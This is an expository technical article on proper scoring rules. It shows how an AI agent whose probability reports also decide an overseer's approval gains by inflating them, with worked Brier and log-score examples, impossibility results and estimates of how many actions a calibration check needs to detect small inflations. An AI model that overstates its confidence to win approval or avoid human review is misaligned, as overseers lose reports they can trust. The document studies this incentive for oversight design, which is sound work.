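# Why accuracy scores and approval payments conflict when AI agents report probabilities to overseers

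## What does a proper scoring rule promise?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what then happens. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the formula computes a score from the 70% and whether it rains. Meteorologists developed much of the method to check weather forecasts. Statisticians and economists use the same formulas to pay experts for honest opinions, and researchers on AI oversight have recently begun using them too. An AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as changing code or placing orders) may be better able than its overseer to predict whether its next action will work, so the overseer can ask it for a probability and score the answer. A conflict can arise when the overseer also uses that answer to decide whether the agent may act, and the agent benefits from being allowed to act.

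Take the smallest possible case, with one agent, one proposed action and one outcome x, which is 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent has a belief p, its own probability that the action will succeed. It gives the overseer a report r. The report is truthful if r = p. The overseer sees the report and later the outcome, but never the belief. Once the outcome is in, the scoring rule pays the agent S(r, 1) after a success or S(r, 0) after a failure. Before that, the agent can only work with its expected score, which weights the two payments by its belief:

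p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the truthful one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give these definitions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which most later work relies on. Neither definition requires the agent's belief to be accurate, so a strictly proper rule gives even a badly informed agent a reason to report its belief faithfully.

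### Truth under the Brier score

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters under an arbitrary grading system would start "playing the system", forecasting whatever graded well in place of what they expected. His remedy was to charge the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. An action reported at 0.7 then costs the agent 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. (Brier's own formula adds up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no event. The figures here count the gap once, as Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) do in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*.)

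The agent's expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiply out and rearrange, and this becomes

(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The second term reflects the agent's uncertainty and does not depend on r. The agent therefore minimizes its expected loss only by reporting the probability it believes. An agent that believes 0.5 expects to lose 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.29 if it reports 0.7, so exaggerating adds 0.04 to its expected loss.

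Without the squaring, the loss would be the plain gap between r and x, and an agent could usually lower its expected loss by misreporting its belief. The expected loss under this linear score is p + r(1 − 2p), which is a straight line in r, so its lowest point is at one end. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the linear score always rewards a move to 0 or 1, except at a belief of exactly one half, where every report does equally well. The overseer would learn only which side of one half the agent's belief lies on.

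The zero-one score is a middle case. It is 1 if the outcome that the agent called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, and Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected score. The score gives the agent no reason either to lie or to be honest, so even the slightest outside incentive to report a high number would be enough to make it report one.

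### The curve behind every proper rule

Infinitely many strictly proper rules exist, and they all have one form. John McCarthy described it in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version. Start from any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upward all the way along. This is the generator of the rule. (Assume that it is smooth, so that it has a slope G′ and a curvature G″.) Then pay

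S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) after a success, and

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r) after a failure.

Weight these by p and 1 − p, and the expected score comes out as

G(r) + G′(r)(p − r)

This expression, the Savage representation, is the equation of a tangent line. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Braverman and Oshri (2014) use the line that touches the curve at the agent's report to explain the payments. The line's height at 1 is the agent's payment after a success, and its height at 0 is the payment after a failure. An agent with belief p expects to earn the line's height at p. Since the curve bends upward, each tangent lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The tangent that is highest at p is therefore the one touching the curve at p, so the agent expects to earn the most by reporting p.

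Conversely, every proper rule has a convex generator, and *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a short proof. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief p, because p only sets the weights on two fixed payments. Under a proper rule, a truthful agent earns the highest value that any of these lines reaches at its belief. The truthful agent's expected score therefore follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always convex. This edge is the generator, so G(p) is the expected score of a truthful agent with belief p. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses the same observation to treat scoring rules and auction-like mechanisms in one theory.

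The cost of a lie is now easy to read off. It is the vertical distance at p between the curve and the tangent that the agent chose:

D = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

Mathematicians know this misreporting cost as a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, taken as minus the squared gap so that higher is better, the generator is G(p) = p² − p and D works out to (r − p)². The earlier example checks. At a report of 0.7 the curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4, so the tangent passes through −0.29 at a belief of 0.5, where the curve itself stands at −0.25. The distance is 0.04. (Signs are a nuisance in this literature. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, observes that most recent work treats scores as losses to minimise, whereas Gneiting and Raftery treat them as rewards.)

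The other standard rule is the log score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to whatever happened: ln r after a success, ln(1 − r) after a failure. Its generator is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its misreporting cost is

D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. The two rules agree that truth is best and disagree a lot about how bad particular lies are.

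| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.087 |
| 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | infinite |

The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. Under the Brier score, an exaggeration of 0.2 loses the agent the same amount at any probability. Under the log score, it loses the agent about five times as much near certainty as in the middle of the range, and an agent that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

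The difference comes from the curvature of the generator G. The derivative of D with respect to the report is (r − p)G″(r), so the expected score lost by exaggerating slightly more depends on both the existing gap and the curvature at the report. For the Brier score, G″ is 2 everywhere. For the log score, it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.99. At r = p the derivative is zero whatever the rule, and near the truth D is roughly ½G″(p)(r − p)². Under the Brier score, the penalty for a lie of one percentage point is one four-hundredth of the penalty for a lie of twenty points. A strictly proper rule therefore gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid large lies but very little incentive to avoid tiny ones. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) derives the same quadratic pattern for a different family of rules, in a model of AI oversight where the agent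 reports how well informed it is.

The curvature can also be read as a measure of how much different people's decisions count, an idea Gneiting and Raftery trace to work by Mark Schervish in 1989. Suppose many people rely on the report, and each acts if it exceeds a personal threshold t. If the agent believes 0.5 but reports 0.7, it misleads only the people whose thresholds lie in between, and a person with threshold t loses t − 0.5 by acting. D is the sum of these losses, weighted by G″(t). The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1.

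### What the guarantee assumes

All of this holds for an agent that maximises its expected score. An agent that dislikes risk shades its report towards one half, where the Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. Braverman and Oshri review the known remedies. A principal who knows the agent's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to fit, and one who does not can measure it first or use a specially built rule. A Brier score can also stop being proper when it is quoted relative to that of a reference forecast, as weather services often do. This happens when the reference comes from the same sample of outcomes, although the advantage from gaming the resulting "skill score" fades as the number of forecasts grows.

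The guarantee also assumes that the agent has a belief to report. Braverman and Oshri find this unreasonable in many settings, since an expert with an expensive medical test has no real opinion until somebody pays to run it. Under a proper rule, the agent does best by reporting its belief honestly, whether that belief is a lazy guess or a careful estimate. It will do more work only if the expected gain in score makes the work worthwhile.

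The overseer must also observe the outcome whatever the agent reports. This holds for weather forecasts, which don't affect whether it rains. But if the overseer refuses an action, it never happens, so there is no outcome to score, which is a separate problem.

Finally, nothing else that the agent values may depend on the report. The agent may still care about the outcome. Suppose that it gains 10 whenever the action succeeds. That adds 10p to its expected payoff whatever it reports, so the best report doesn't change. Gneiting and Raftery note that, in general, a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when a function of the outcome alone is added to it. But the proof no longer holds if the agent has another payoff that varies with the report r, as the value of being approved does. Lovén's honesty result covers an agent that maximises expected score. He warns that other incentives in the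 agent's objective can break properness, and he leaves them outside the scope of his paper.

A strictly proper scoring rule may not produce truthful reports if those reports have other consequences for the reporter. In the prediction markets that Chen and Waggoner study, traders take turns revising a public probability, and the same strictly proper rule pays them for improving it on every turn. A trader reports truthfully on her last turn, but her earlier reports also inform the other traders, whose later moves affect what she can still earn. Chen and Waggoner prove that, under some technical conditions, all traders withhold their information for as long as possible when their pieces of information are worth more together than apart.

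### Truthful reports and calibrated ones

People use "calibrated" for two properties. The first is truthfulness on every action (r = p), which a strictly proper rule rewards. The second is agreement on average, meaning that about 70% of the actions reported at 70% succeed. Statisticians use the word only for the second, and an agent can be calibrated in that sense without being truthful on every action.

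Suppose an agent proposes a hundred actions. It accurately believes that fifty of them each have a 0.9 chance of success and the other fifty a 0.5 chance, but it reports 0.7 for all of them. About seventy succeed, so the reports are calibrated, even though none of them matches what the agent believes. An overseer who wants to stop the actions with a 0.5 chance can't use these reports to identify them. Gneiting and Raftery mention a weather forecaster who issues the long-run local frequency every day. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness, their term for how close forecasts like these come to 0 or 1. Brier had seen the problem in 1950. In his paper, ten actual rain forecasts score 0.19 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have matched that frequency but scored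 0.42.

The converse fails as well. An agent that sincerely believes 0.9 about actions of which half succeed is truthful and badly calibrated.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It can be split into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling cases apart, plus a remainder that depends only on how often the event occurs. Kolassa works through an example with 64 predictions at five levels of probability. The score of 0.199 consists of 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.061 for telling cases apart, plus 0.249 for the remainder (the parts do not quite add up because of rounding). Miscalibration is the smallest of the three, so a check on calibration alone would miss most of what separates a useful forecaster from a useless one.

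The same split applies to the agent with the hundred actions. Its miscalibration penalty is zero, and so is its credit for telling cases apart. Its expected loss is 0.21 per action, but would have been 0.17 if it had reported its beliefs. The difference is again 0.04, the added loss from reporting a probability 0.2 away from the agent's belief. The overseer cannot detect this added loss by comparing the 70% reports with the 70% success rate, and without access to the beliefs has no direct way to tell that the agent could have achieved 0.17.

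## What happens when the same report also decides approval?

Suppose a mayor asks a forecaster how likely it is to rain next weekend. If rain looks unlikely, she will hold a ceremony in the park. Otherwise, she will rent a banquet hall. A scoring rule may pay the forecaster for accuracy, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and also benefits if the mayor rents it, so the forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) uses this example to introduce an expert whose payoff is a score plus the value of the decision that the forecast brings about.

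Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, apply the same payoff to an AI agent that needs permission to act. The overseer first commits to an approval rule q, where q(r) is the probability of approving the action after a report r. The agent knows the rule and chooses the report that maximises

γ · q(r) − β · D(p, r)

The first term is the expected value of approval, where the approval stake γ is what approval is worth to the agent and q(r) is the probability that report r gets it. The second term is the expected accuracy score the agent loses by misreporting. D is the size of that loss, (r − p)² under the Brier score, and the accuracy weight β converts it into the same units as γ. (The agent's full expected score also includes G(p), the expected score of a truthful report, but the choice of report doesn't affect it.) Doubling both γ and β doubles the value of every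 report without changing which one is best, so the agent's choice depends only on the stake ratio γ/β. At a ratio of 0.09, the agent would give up as much as 0.09 of expected accuracy score to guarantee approval it otherwise had no chance of getting.

The formula assumes that the overseer scores the report whether or not it approves the action. An overseer that refuses a code change would need another way to find out whether the change would have worked, such as running it in a test copy of the system. The assumption gives the overseer information it might not have in practice, but it separates the conflict between the two payments from the problem of missing outcomes.

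### Why an agent might value approval

The most obvious reason an agent benefits from approval is that it is rewarded for finished tasks and can't finish a task it isn't allowed to start. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) set the agent's task reward to zero if the overseer refuses, so the agent's stake in approval is the task reward multiplied by a weight on acting autonomously. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an agent that collects a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it then fails. They argue that nobody has to design such a motive, because tuning a model on human feedback can teach it to manipulate and flatter. Their agent receives no score for accuracy, and only concern for its reputation restrains it.

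When refused actions go to a human, approval can also spare the agent penalties for involving people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) penalizes a system for each question it submits, for the time a human spends answering, and for each period a task remains unfinished. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) subtracts a penalty for using the user's attention from the task reward, and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the labour cost of passing a decision to a human against the cost of an error. These penalties are reasonable, since an agent that escalates everything saves nobody any work, but they also give the agent an incentive to report a probability high enough to avoid review.

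A reward can discourage pointless questions to a human without penalizing every interruption. In the training runs of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the agent loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question but gains 0.3 for one about a real obstacle.

Some language models are already trained with payments for accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier term for the model's stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) applies a similar reward to agents that use tools, but gives the Brier term a weight of one third. At full weight, correct and wrong answers earned the same reward when the stated confidence was zero. With the smaller weight, the correct answer earned more. Neither reward includes a payment for approval. If a designer added one worth 0.03, the stake ratio would be 0.03 with the full Brier term and 0.09 with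 the reduced one. So a designer who lowers the accuracy weight for an unrelated reason also makes approval worth more relative to accuracy.

Lovén and colleagues present the payoff as a simplified description of what training rewards. If training favours reports that do well on the sum of the two payments, it can push a model towards the same inflated reports that a calculating agent would choose, even if the model never calculates the value of lying.

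### A fixed bar

Under the simplest approval rule, a step rule, the overseer approves every action reported at or above a set bar and refuses the rest. In this example, the bar is 0.7, the Brier score measures accuracy, and the stake ratio is 0.09.

An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 and reports it truthfully loses no expected score but is refused approval. If it reports 0.7 instead, it loses 0.2² = 0.04 in expected score and gains approval, which is worth 0.09 in the same units, so lying leaves it 0.05 better off. Reporting 0.8 would lower its expected score by 0.09 with no added benefit, since 0.7 already secures approval. The agent therefore reports 0.7, the approval threshold.

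At a belief of 0.4, reporting 0.7 costs 0.09, which is exactly what approval is worth, and the agent is indifferent. Below 0.4 the lie costs more than it brings in. An agent that believes 0.3 would lose 0.16, so it reports 0.3 and accepts the refusal. An agent with a belief of 0.7 or more gets approval by telling the truth. The best reports are therefore:

- the belief itself, for beliefs below 0.4;
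- 0.7, for every belief above 0.4 and up to 0.7;
- the belief itself, for beliefs above 0.7.

For any bar above the agent's belief, the lie pays when

γ/β > (bar − p)²

which Lovén and colleagues state in their own notation. Rearranged, the condition says that an agent inflates if its belief lies less than √(γ/β) below the bar. The square root makes the band of inflating beliefs shrink slowly. Cutting the stake ratio from 0.09 to 0.0009, a hundredfold, narrows the band only tenfold, to beliefs between 0.67 and 0.7. These agents are so close to the bar that the lie costs them almost nothing. At a belief of 0.69 it costs 0.0001.

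The lies destroy more information than they might seem to individually. If the agent's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overseer will see no reports between 0.4 and 0.7, and many at exactly 0.7. The actions reported at 0.7 succeed 55% of the time on average. The overseer can't tell from the number which of them had a 0.41 chance and which had a 0.69 chance, although it may still be able to approve the right ones if it moves the approval bar.

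The fixed value of approval is a simplification. Suppose instead that the agent earns its reward only if the approved action succeeds. A bonus for success did not distort reports when the action went ahead regardless of them, but now the agent needs approval to earn it, so approval is worth γp. The agent then gains by inflating its report when 0.09p exceeds (0.7 − p)², which happens for beliefs between 0.49 and 0.7. This range is narrower than with a fixed value because an agent that expects to fail gains less from approval. An agent with a belief of 0.5 still inflates its report, since it gains 0.045 from approval and loses 0.04 in accuracy score.

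With another strictly proper score, the agent gains by inflating its report to the bar when γ/β > D(p, bar), where D is the expected score it loses by reporting the bar instead of its belief p. The Brier and log scores use different units, so they have to be matched before they can be compared fairly. One way is to give the log score half the accuracy weight, so that both scores penalize a tiny misreport equally when the belief is 0.5. The stake ratio γ/β is then 0.18 for the log score and 0.09 for the Brier score. The choice of score matters more when the bar is high. With the bar at 0.7, inflation begins at a belief of about 0.41 under the log score and 0.40 under the Brier score. With the bar at 0.95, it begins at about 0.78 under the log score and 0.65 under the Brier score, because the log score penalizes misreports near certainty more heavily.

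### A chance of approval that rises smoothly

Many overseers don't announce a bar. Boutilier considers a decision maker who keeps the policy secret, and concludes that secrecy weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it. To an agent that is unsure where the bar stands, a higher report means a better chance of clearing it. If the agent's uncertainty has the right bell shape around 0.7, the chance of approval follows a logistic curve,

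q(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − 0.7)/0.1))

where 0.7 is the centre and 0.1 the width. The same formula describes an overseer that deliberately approves at random with these probabilities. A report of 0.5 has a 12% chance of approval, 0.7 has a 50% chance and 0.9 has an 88% chance.

The agent now has to decide how far to exaggerate. Raising the report by a small amount adds γq′(r) per unit to the expected value of approval, where q′ is the slope of the approval rule. It costs βG″(r)(r − p) per unit in expected score, because the derivative of D is (r − p)G″(r). At the best report the two are equal:

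γq′(r) = βG″(r)(r − p)

Dividing through gives the inflation, the amount by which the best report exceeds the belief:

r − p = γq′(r) / (βG″(r))

Agents inflate more when approval is worth more or rises more steeply with the report, and less when the score's generator is more sharply curved. The equation is exact at an interior optimum, but the report r appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to evaluate the slope and the curvature at the belief p, since r is close to p when the stake is small. Lovén and colleagues derive this approximation for the Brier score in their Behavioral Perturbation Lemma and extend it to general scores in a corollary. For the Brier score, G″ is 2, so inflation is about γq′(p)/(2β). For the log score, it is about γq′(p)p(1 − p)/β.

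With the accuracy weights matched at one half as before, inflation under the log score is 4p(1 − p) times inflation under the Brier score. The two are equal at a belief of 0.5, but inflation under the log score is only about a third as large at 0.9 and about a fifth as large at 0.95.

The formula divides by the generator's curvature, so it fails where the curvature is zero. Lovén and colleagues give the example of the generator (p − ½)⁴, which is strictly convex but has zero curvature at one half. The resulting score is strictly proper, but it barely penalizes small lies there, and inflation grows with the cube root of the stake ratio. Making the stake one thousand times smaller would reduce inflation only about tenfold.

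### When the formula misses

In the earlier Brier score example, the stake ratio is 0.09 and the belief is 0.5. The logistic rule has a slope of about 1.05 at 0.5, so the approximate inflation is 0.045 × 1.05, or about 0.047. The formula therefore gives a report of about 0.547, while the exact optimum is about 0.58.

The gap arises because the approval rule gets steeper as the report approaches 0.7. At a report of 0.547, the slope is already 1.47, and a little more exaggeration still adds more to the agent's expected approval payment than it takes from its expected score. At 0.58 the slope is 1.78. Multiplying that by 0.045 gives 0.08, which equals the inflation at that report, so the exact equation holds. Reporting 0.58 nearly doubles the agent's chance of approval, from 12% to 23%, and lowers its expected score by 0.0064. An estimate that allows for the change in slope near 0.5 gives 0.574,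 which closes most of the gap.

Above the centre of the curve, the formula instead overestimates the best report. For an agent that believes 0.8, the formula gives 0.889, but the best report is only about 0.862 because the curve flattens as the report rises. Under the step rule, this agent would have told the truth, because 0.8 already cleared the bar. Hiding the bar therefore reduces exaggeration by the agent that believes 0.5, which reported 0.7 before, but gives agents that used to be truthful a reason to exaggerate.

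A much steeper approval rule can make the formula useless. If the width of the logistic curve falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and nothing else changes, the curve is almost flat at a report of 0.5, and the formula predicts an inflation of 0.0001. But the best report is about 0.74. Its 88% chance of approval adds 0.079 to the agent's expected reward, while its inaccuracy subtracts 0.057. The agent finds this report only by comparing distant options, because small steps away from 0.5 gain it almost nothing. As the stake ratio rises from zero, the best report stays very near 0.5 until the ratio reaches about 0.065, then jumps to about 0.73. Lovén and colleagues warn of such jumps, and their formula applies only when the stake is small enough to rule them out. As the width shrinks towards zero, the logistic curve turns into the step rule, and the best report jumps to the bar.

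### Why a small stake still moves the report

Even a small approval stake gives the agent a reason to exaggerate if the approval rule is smooth and has some slope at the agent's belief. At the truthful report, the expected loss in accuracy score from misreporting has zero slope, while the chance of approval is still rising. A tiny exaggeration therefore brings a gain in proportion to its size and lowers the expected accuracy score by almost nothing.

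Putting the approximate inflation into the cost of a small lie, ½G″(p)(r − p)², gives the expected score lost:

D ≈ (γ/β)² · q′(p)² / (2G″(p))

The inflation is proportional to the stake ratio, and the score lost is proportional to the square of that ratio. Lovén and Tarkoma prove both results and show that they also hold for reports with several numbers. The figures below are for a belief of 0.5 and the logistic rule with a width of 0.1. Both amounts in each row are in units of Brier score.

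| Stake ratio | Best report | Value of the extra chance of approval | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.580 | 0.010 | 0.0064 |
| 0.009 | 0.5049 | 0.000047 | 0.000024 |
| 0.0009 | 0.50047 | 0.00000045 | 0.00000022 |

In the lower rows, each time the stake falls to a tenth, the inflation also falls to about a tenth, but the score lost falls to about a hundredth. For small stakes, the extra chance of approval is worth about twice the score the agent gives up. So the agent gains by inflating its report slightly, however little approval is worth.

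A step rule has a different effect because approval changes only at the bar. An agent that believes the probability is 0.5 and faces a bar of 0.7 reports truthfully until the stake ratio exceeds 0.04. A small stake therefore affects only agents whose beliefs are just below the bar, but those agents raise their reports all the way to it.

Slightly inflated reports may each do little harm, but an overseer would struggle to detect them. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the natural test is to compare its reported probabilities with how often the actions succeed. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of scored actions needed for this test grows with the inverse square of the inflation, provided the reports are not close to 0 or 1. By their bound, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, about 940 actions are enough to detect an inflation of 0.08, and about 240,000 are enough for an inflation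 of 0.005.

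## Which approval rules break truthfulness, and does it matter that they are non-affine?

Under both the step rule and the logistic rule, some agents inflate their reports. Changing the shape of the rule can't fix this if the score stays fixed, because every agent stays truthful only if the approval rule ignores the report. This happens, for example, when the overseer approves everything or decides each action by coin toss.

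Any approval rule that is not constant breaks truthfulness, even if it is affine. An affine rule is a straight line, q(r) = a + b·r, and it is constant only when b = 0. Recent papers on AI oversight often say that *non-affine* rules break truthfulness, which is true but misleading because it leaves out straight lines that slope.

### Only a constant payment is harmless

Let h(r) be any payment that depends on the report and ignores the outcome. For approval, measured in units of score, h(r) is γq(r)/β. An agent with belief p then expects

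G(r) + G′(r)(p − r) + h(r)

The derivative of the agent's expected payoff with respect to the report is G″(r)(p − r) + h′(r), since the two G′(r) terms cancel. At the truthful report, r = p, only h′(p) remains. If h′(p) is positive, the agent gains by reporting slightly more than it believes, and if it is negative, by reporting slightly less. So if truthful reporting is best for every belief between 0 and 1, h′ must be zero everywhere, and h is constant. Conversely, a constant h keeps truthful reporting best because it adds the same amount to the payoff from every report. Lovén and colleagues give this proof for a score whose generator G has a continuous second derivative and a payment h with a continuous first derivative.

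The proof doesn't cover a step rule, because a step rule has no slope at its bar, but another argument does. Suppose again that truth is best for every belief, with accuracy measured by the Brier score. An agent with belief p can't gain by reporting r, so h(r) − h(p) is at most (r − p)². An agent with belief r can't gain by reporting p, so h(p) − h(r) is also at most (r − p)². Between any two reports, h therefore changes by no more than the square of the distance between them. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into a hundred equal steps, h changes by at most 0.0001 in each step, and so by at most 0.01 in total. With a thousand steps, the limit on the total falls to 0.001. More steps make the limit as small as we like, so h must be constant.

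The same argument works for other proper scores. The costs of the two lies, reporting r when believing p and reporting p when believing r, add up to (G′(r) − G′(p))(r − p). On any interval strictly inside 0 to 1, the total of these amounts also shrinks to nothing as the steps get finer. Lovén and Tarkoma reach the same conclusion by a different route. In their model the approval rules that make truth optimal are exactly the constant ones. (The log score permits one curiosity at the edge. A bonus for reporting exactly 1 tempts nobody with a lower belief, because such an agent would expect an infinite loss.)

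Both arguments assume that agents can hold any belief. If the possible beliefs have gaps, a rule can treat agents differently and still leave them all honest at a particular stake. Suppose that agents believe either 0.3 or 0.9, and the bar is 0.7. At a stake ratio of 0.09, the agent that believes 0.3 would lose 0.16 by reporting 0.7, so it tells the truth. But it lies once the ratio exceeds 0.16. In general, an agent with belief p prefers some report r with a higher chance of approval to the truth once

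γ/β > D(p, r) / (q(r) − q(p))

where D(p, r) is the cost of reporting r with belief p. This ratio is finite for any report strictly between 0 and 1. If truth is to remain best for every belief that occurs *and at every stake*, then no truthful report can have a higher chance of approval than another. Lovén and Tarkoma state the classical result in this form, which requires h to be constant over the truthful reports.

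They also point out that a rule can give every truthful report the same chance of approval and still not guarantee honesty. If all beliefs lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and the bar for approval is 0.7, no truthful report is approved, so an agent that believes 0.6 still gains by reporting 0.7. To guarantee honesty at every stake, the overseer needs a rule that is constant over all the reports an agent could make.

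### The slope does the work

Lovén and Tarkoma assume more than the proof of their main impossibility theorem needs. They consider a group of agents that has positive probability, rather than a few isolated beliefs, and whose truthful reports don't already earn the best available chance of approval. They assume that the approval rule is non-affine near these agents' truthful reports, and that its slope is non-zero at the truthful reports of a subgroup that also has positive probability. Under these assumptions, however small the stake, truthful reporting is suboptimal for a group of agents with positive probability.

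The proof uses only the approval rule's slope at the truthful report, q′(p). If that slope isn't zero, the payoff has a slope of γq′(p) there, so the agent shifts its report. It doesn't matter whether the rule is curved nearby. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that their result depends on this slope condition, and that non-affinity doesn't imply it.

Lovén and Tarkoma's second application shows that an approval rule can break truthfulness even when it is affine. The operator of an online auction reports the bids it will use to compute the outcome. It pays a penalty of δ times the squared distance between these and the true bids, and it values revenue with weight γ. With two bidders, revenue is a constant κ times the lower bid. Revenue is therefore affine as long as the order of the bids stays the same, and the non-affinity condition is not met. The operator still overstates the lower bid, by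 γκ/(2δ). Lovén and Tarkoma therefore use the lemma about slopes instead to prove the result.

A rule can also be non-affine and leave a particular agent honest. Consider

q(r) = ½ + 4(r − ½)³

The chance of approval rises from 0 at a report of 0 to 1 at a report of 1, but the curve is flat at a report of 0.5. With the Brier score and a stake ratio of 0.09, an agent that believes 0.5 reports 0.5. Agents with nearby beliefs inflate their reports slightly: a belief of 0.4 leads to a report of about 0.405, and a belief of 0.6 to about 0.606. If the agent at 0.5 raised its report by d, its chance of approval would rise by 4d³ and its expected score would fall by d². It gains from this only if the stake ratio exceeds 1/(4d). Since d can't be more than 0.5, the agent keeps reporting 0.5 until the ratio passes 0.5, and then jumps to a report of 1.

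The payoff comparison above proves that every agent at a flat point has such a threshold, provided that some other report offers a better chance of approval. An agent may start misreporting sooner if the rule curves upward at the flat point. Once γq″(p) exceeds βG″(p), the truthful report is a local minimum of the agent's payoff, and a small lie in either direction raises that payoff.

An agent has no incentive to misreport if its truthful report already has the highest chance of approval. Suppose an overseer distrusts very confident agents and is most likely to approve a report of 0.8. An agent that believes 0.8 tells the truth at any stake. Agents with lower or higher beliefs shift their reports towards 0.8, so the more confident ones understate their beliefs. Lovén and colleagues set such rules aside as a separate case, though they note that their formula for inflation gives deflation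 where the approval rule's slope is negative.

Under a step rule, the slope is zero for every agent below the bar, so only the earlier comparison between the truth and the bar can show who lies. At any stake, agents close enough to the bar misreport, as Lovén and colleagues show in a separate argument for step rules. A non-zero slope therefore identifies agents who lie at *arbitrarily small* stakes, but agents with zero slope may still lie when the stake is larger.

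### Scores with a corner at the truth

The slope argument relies on tiny lies carrying almost no penalty. If the penalty were instead proportional to the size of the lie, even a tiny lie would noticeably lower the agent's score, and a small gain in approval might not make up for it. Lovén and Tarkoma give an example from the auction. When the penalty is proportional to the distance between the reported and true bids, its graph has a corner at the truth, and the operator stays faithful as long as the penalty rises faster than the revenue it could gain by misreporting.

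Applied to probabilities, the penalty would be |r − p|. Under the straight-line rule q(r) = r with a stake ratio of 0.09, the agent would gain 0.09 of a point and lose a full point for each point of exaggeration, so it would tell the truth. The logistic rule with a width of 0.1 never has a slope above 2.5, so the agent would gain at most 0.225 per unit of exaggeration and would also be truthful. A step rule would still fail, because an agent whose probability is less than 0.09 below the bar would gain 0.09 by reporting at the bar and lose less than that to the penalty.

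But an overseer that sees only whether the action succeeded can't apply this penalty, because it doesn't know p. For any given report, the expected value of a payment based on the outcome is a straight line in the agent's belief, while |r − p| has a corner at p = r. The overseer could use |r − x| instead, with the outcome in place of the belief, but that is the linear score, which already pushes agents to report 0 or 1. In the auction, the true bids are recorded and could in principle be used to check the operator, but there is no such record of an agent's belief.

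A generator with a corner doesn't help either, because the argument with many small steps doesn't require a smooth generator. If approval varies with reports strictly between 0 and 1, no proper score of a yes-or-no outcome keeps all agents honest at any fixed stake. Lovén and Tarkoma describe a valid exception, but it applies only in settings where the overseer can eventually compare the report with the truth itself.

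### What a straight line does

Suppose that the overseer approves with a probability equal to the report, q(r) = r. With the Brier score and a stake ratio of 0.09, the agent maximises 0.09r − (r − p)², which is highest at

r = p + 0.045

Each agent adds 0.045 to its belief, up to a maximum report of 1. A belief of 0.3 leads to a report of 0.345, and a belief of 0.5 leads to 0.545. Every agent with a belief below 1 therefore overstates it, and those with beliefs above 0.955 all report exactly 1. The overseer can recover the belief behind any report below 1 by subtracting 0.045.

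Under the log score, the same straight-line approval rule inflates reports by an amount that depends on the agent's belief. With the accuracy weight matched to the Brier score as before, the stake ratio is 0.18, and the best report r for a belief p satisfies r − p = 0.18·r(1 − r). Inflation is about 0.045 at a belief of 0.5, 0.014 at 0.9 and 0.007 at 0.95. The overseer can't correct every report by subtracting the same amount, but can calculate the belief behind each one. A report of 0.9, for example, comes from a belief of 0.9 − 0.18 × 0.09, or about 0.884. The log score has an advantage over the Brier score here, because under the log score no agent with a belief below 1 reports 1.

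Suppose the approval rule is q(r) = r², which is non-affine. With the Brier score and a stake ratio of 0.09, an agent that believes probability p does best to report p/0.91, capped at 1, so a belief of 0.5 becomes a report of about 0.549. The overseer can still recover the agent's belief from any report below 1 by multiplying it by 0.91.

The table compares these rules with the two from earlier, all under the Brier score with a stake ratio of 0.09.

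| Approval rule | Affine? | Report at belief 0.5 | How the overseer recovers the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, q = 0.5 | yes | 0.500 | takes the report as it stands |
| Straight line, q = r | yes | 0.545 | subtracts 0.045, for reports below 1 |
| Square, q = r² | no | 0.549 | multiplies by 0.91, for reports below 1 |
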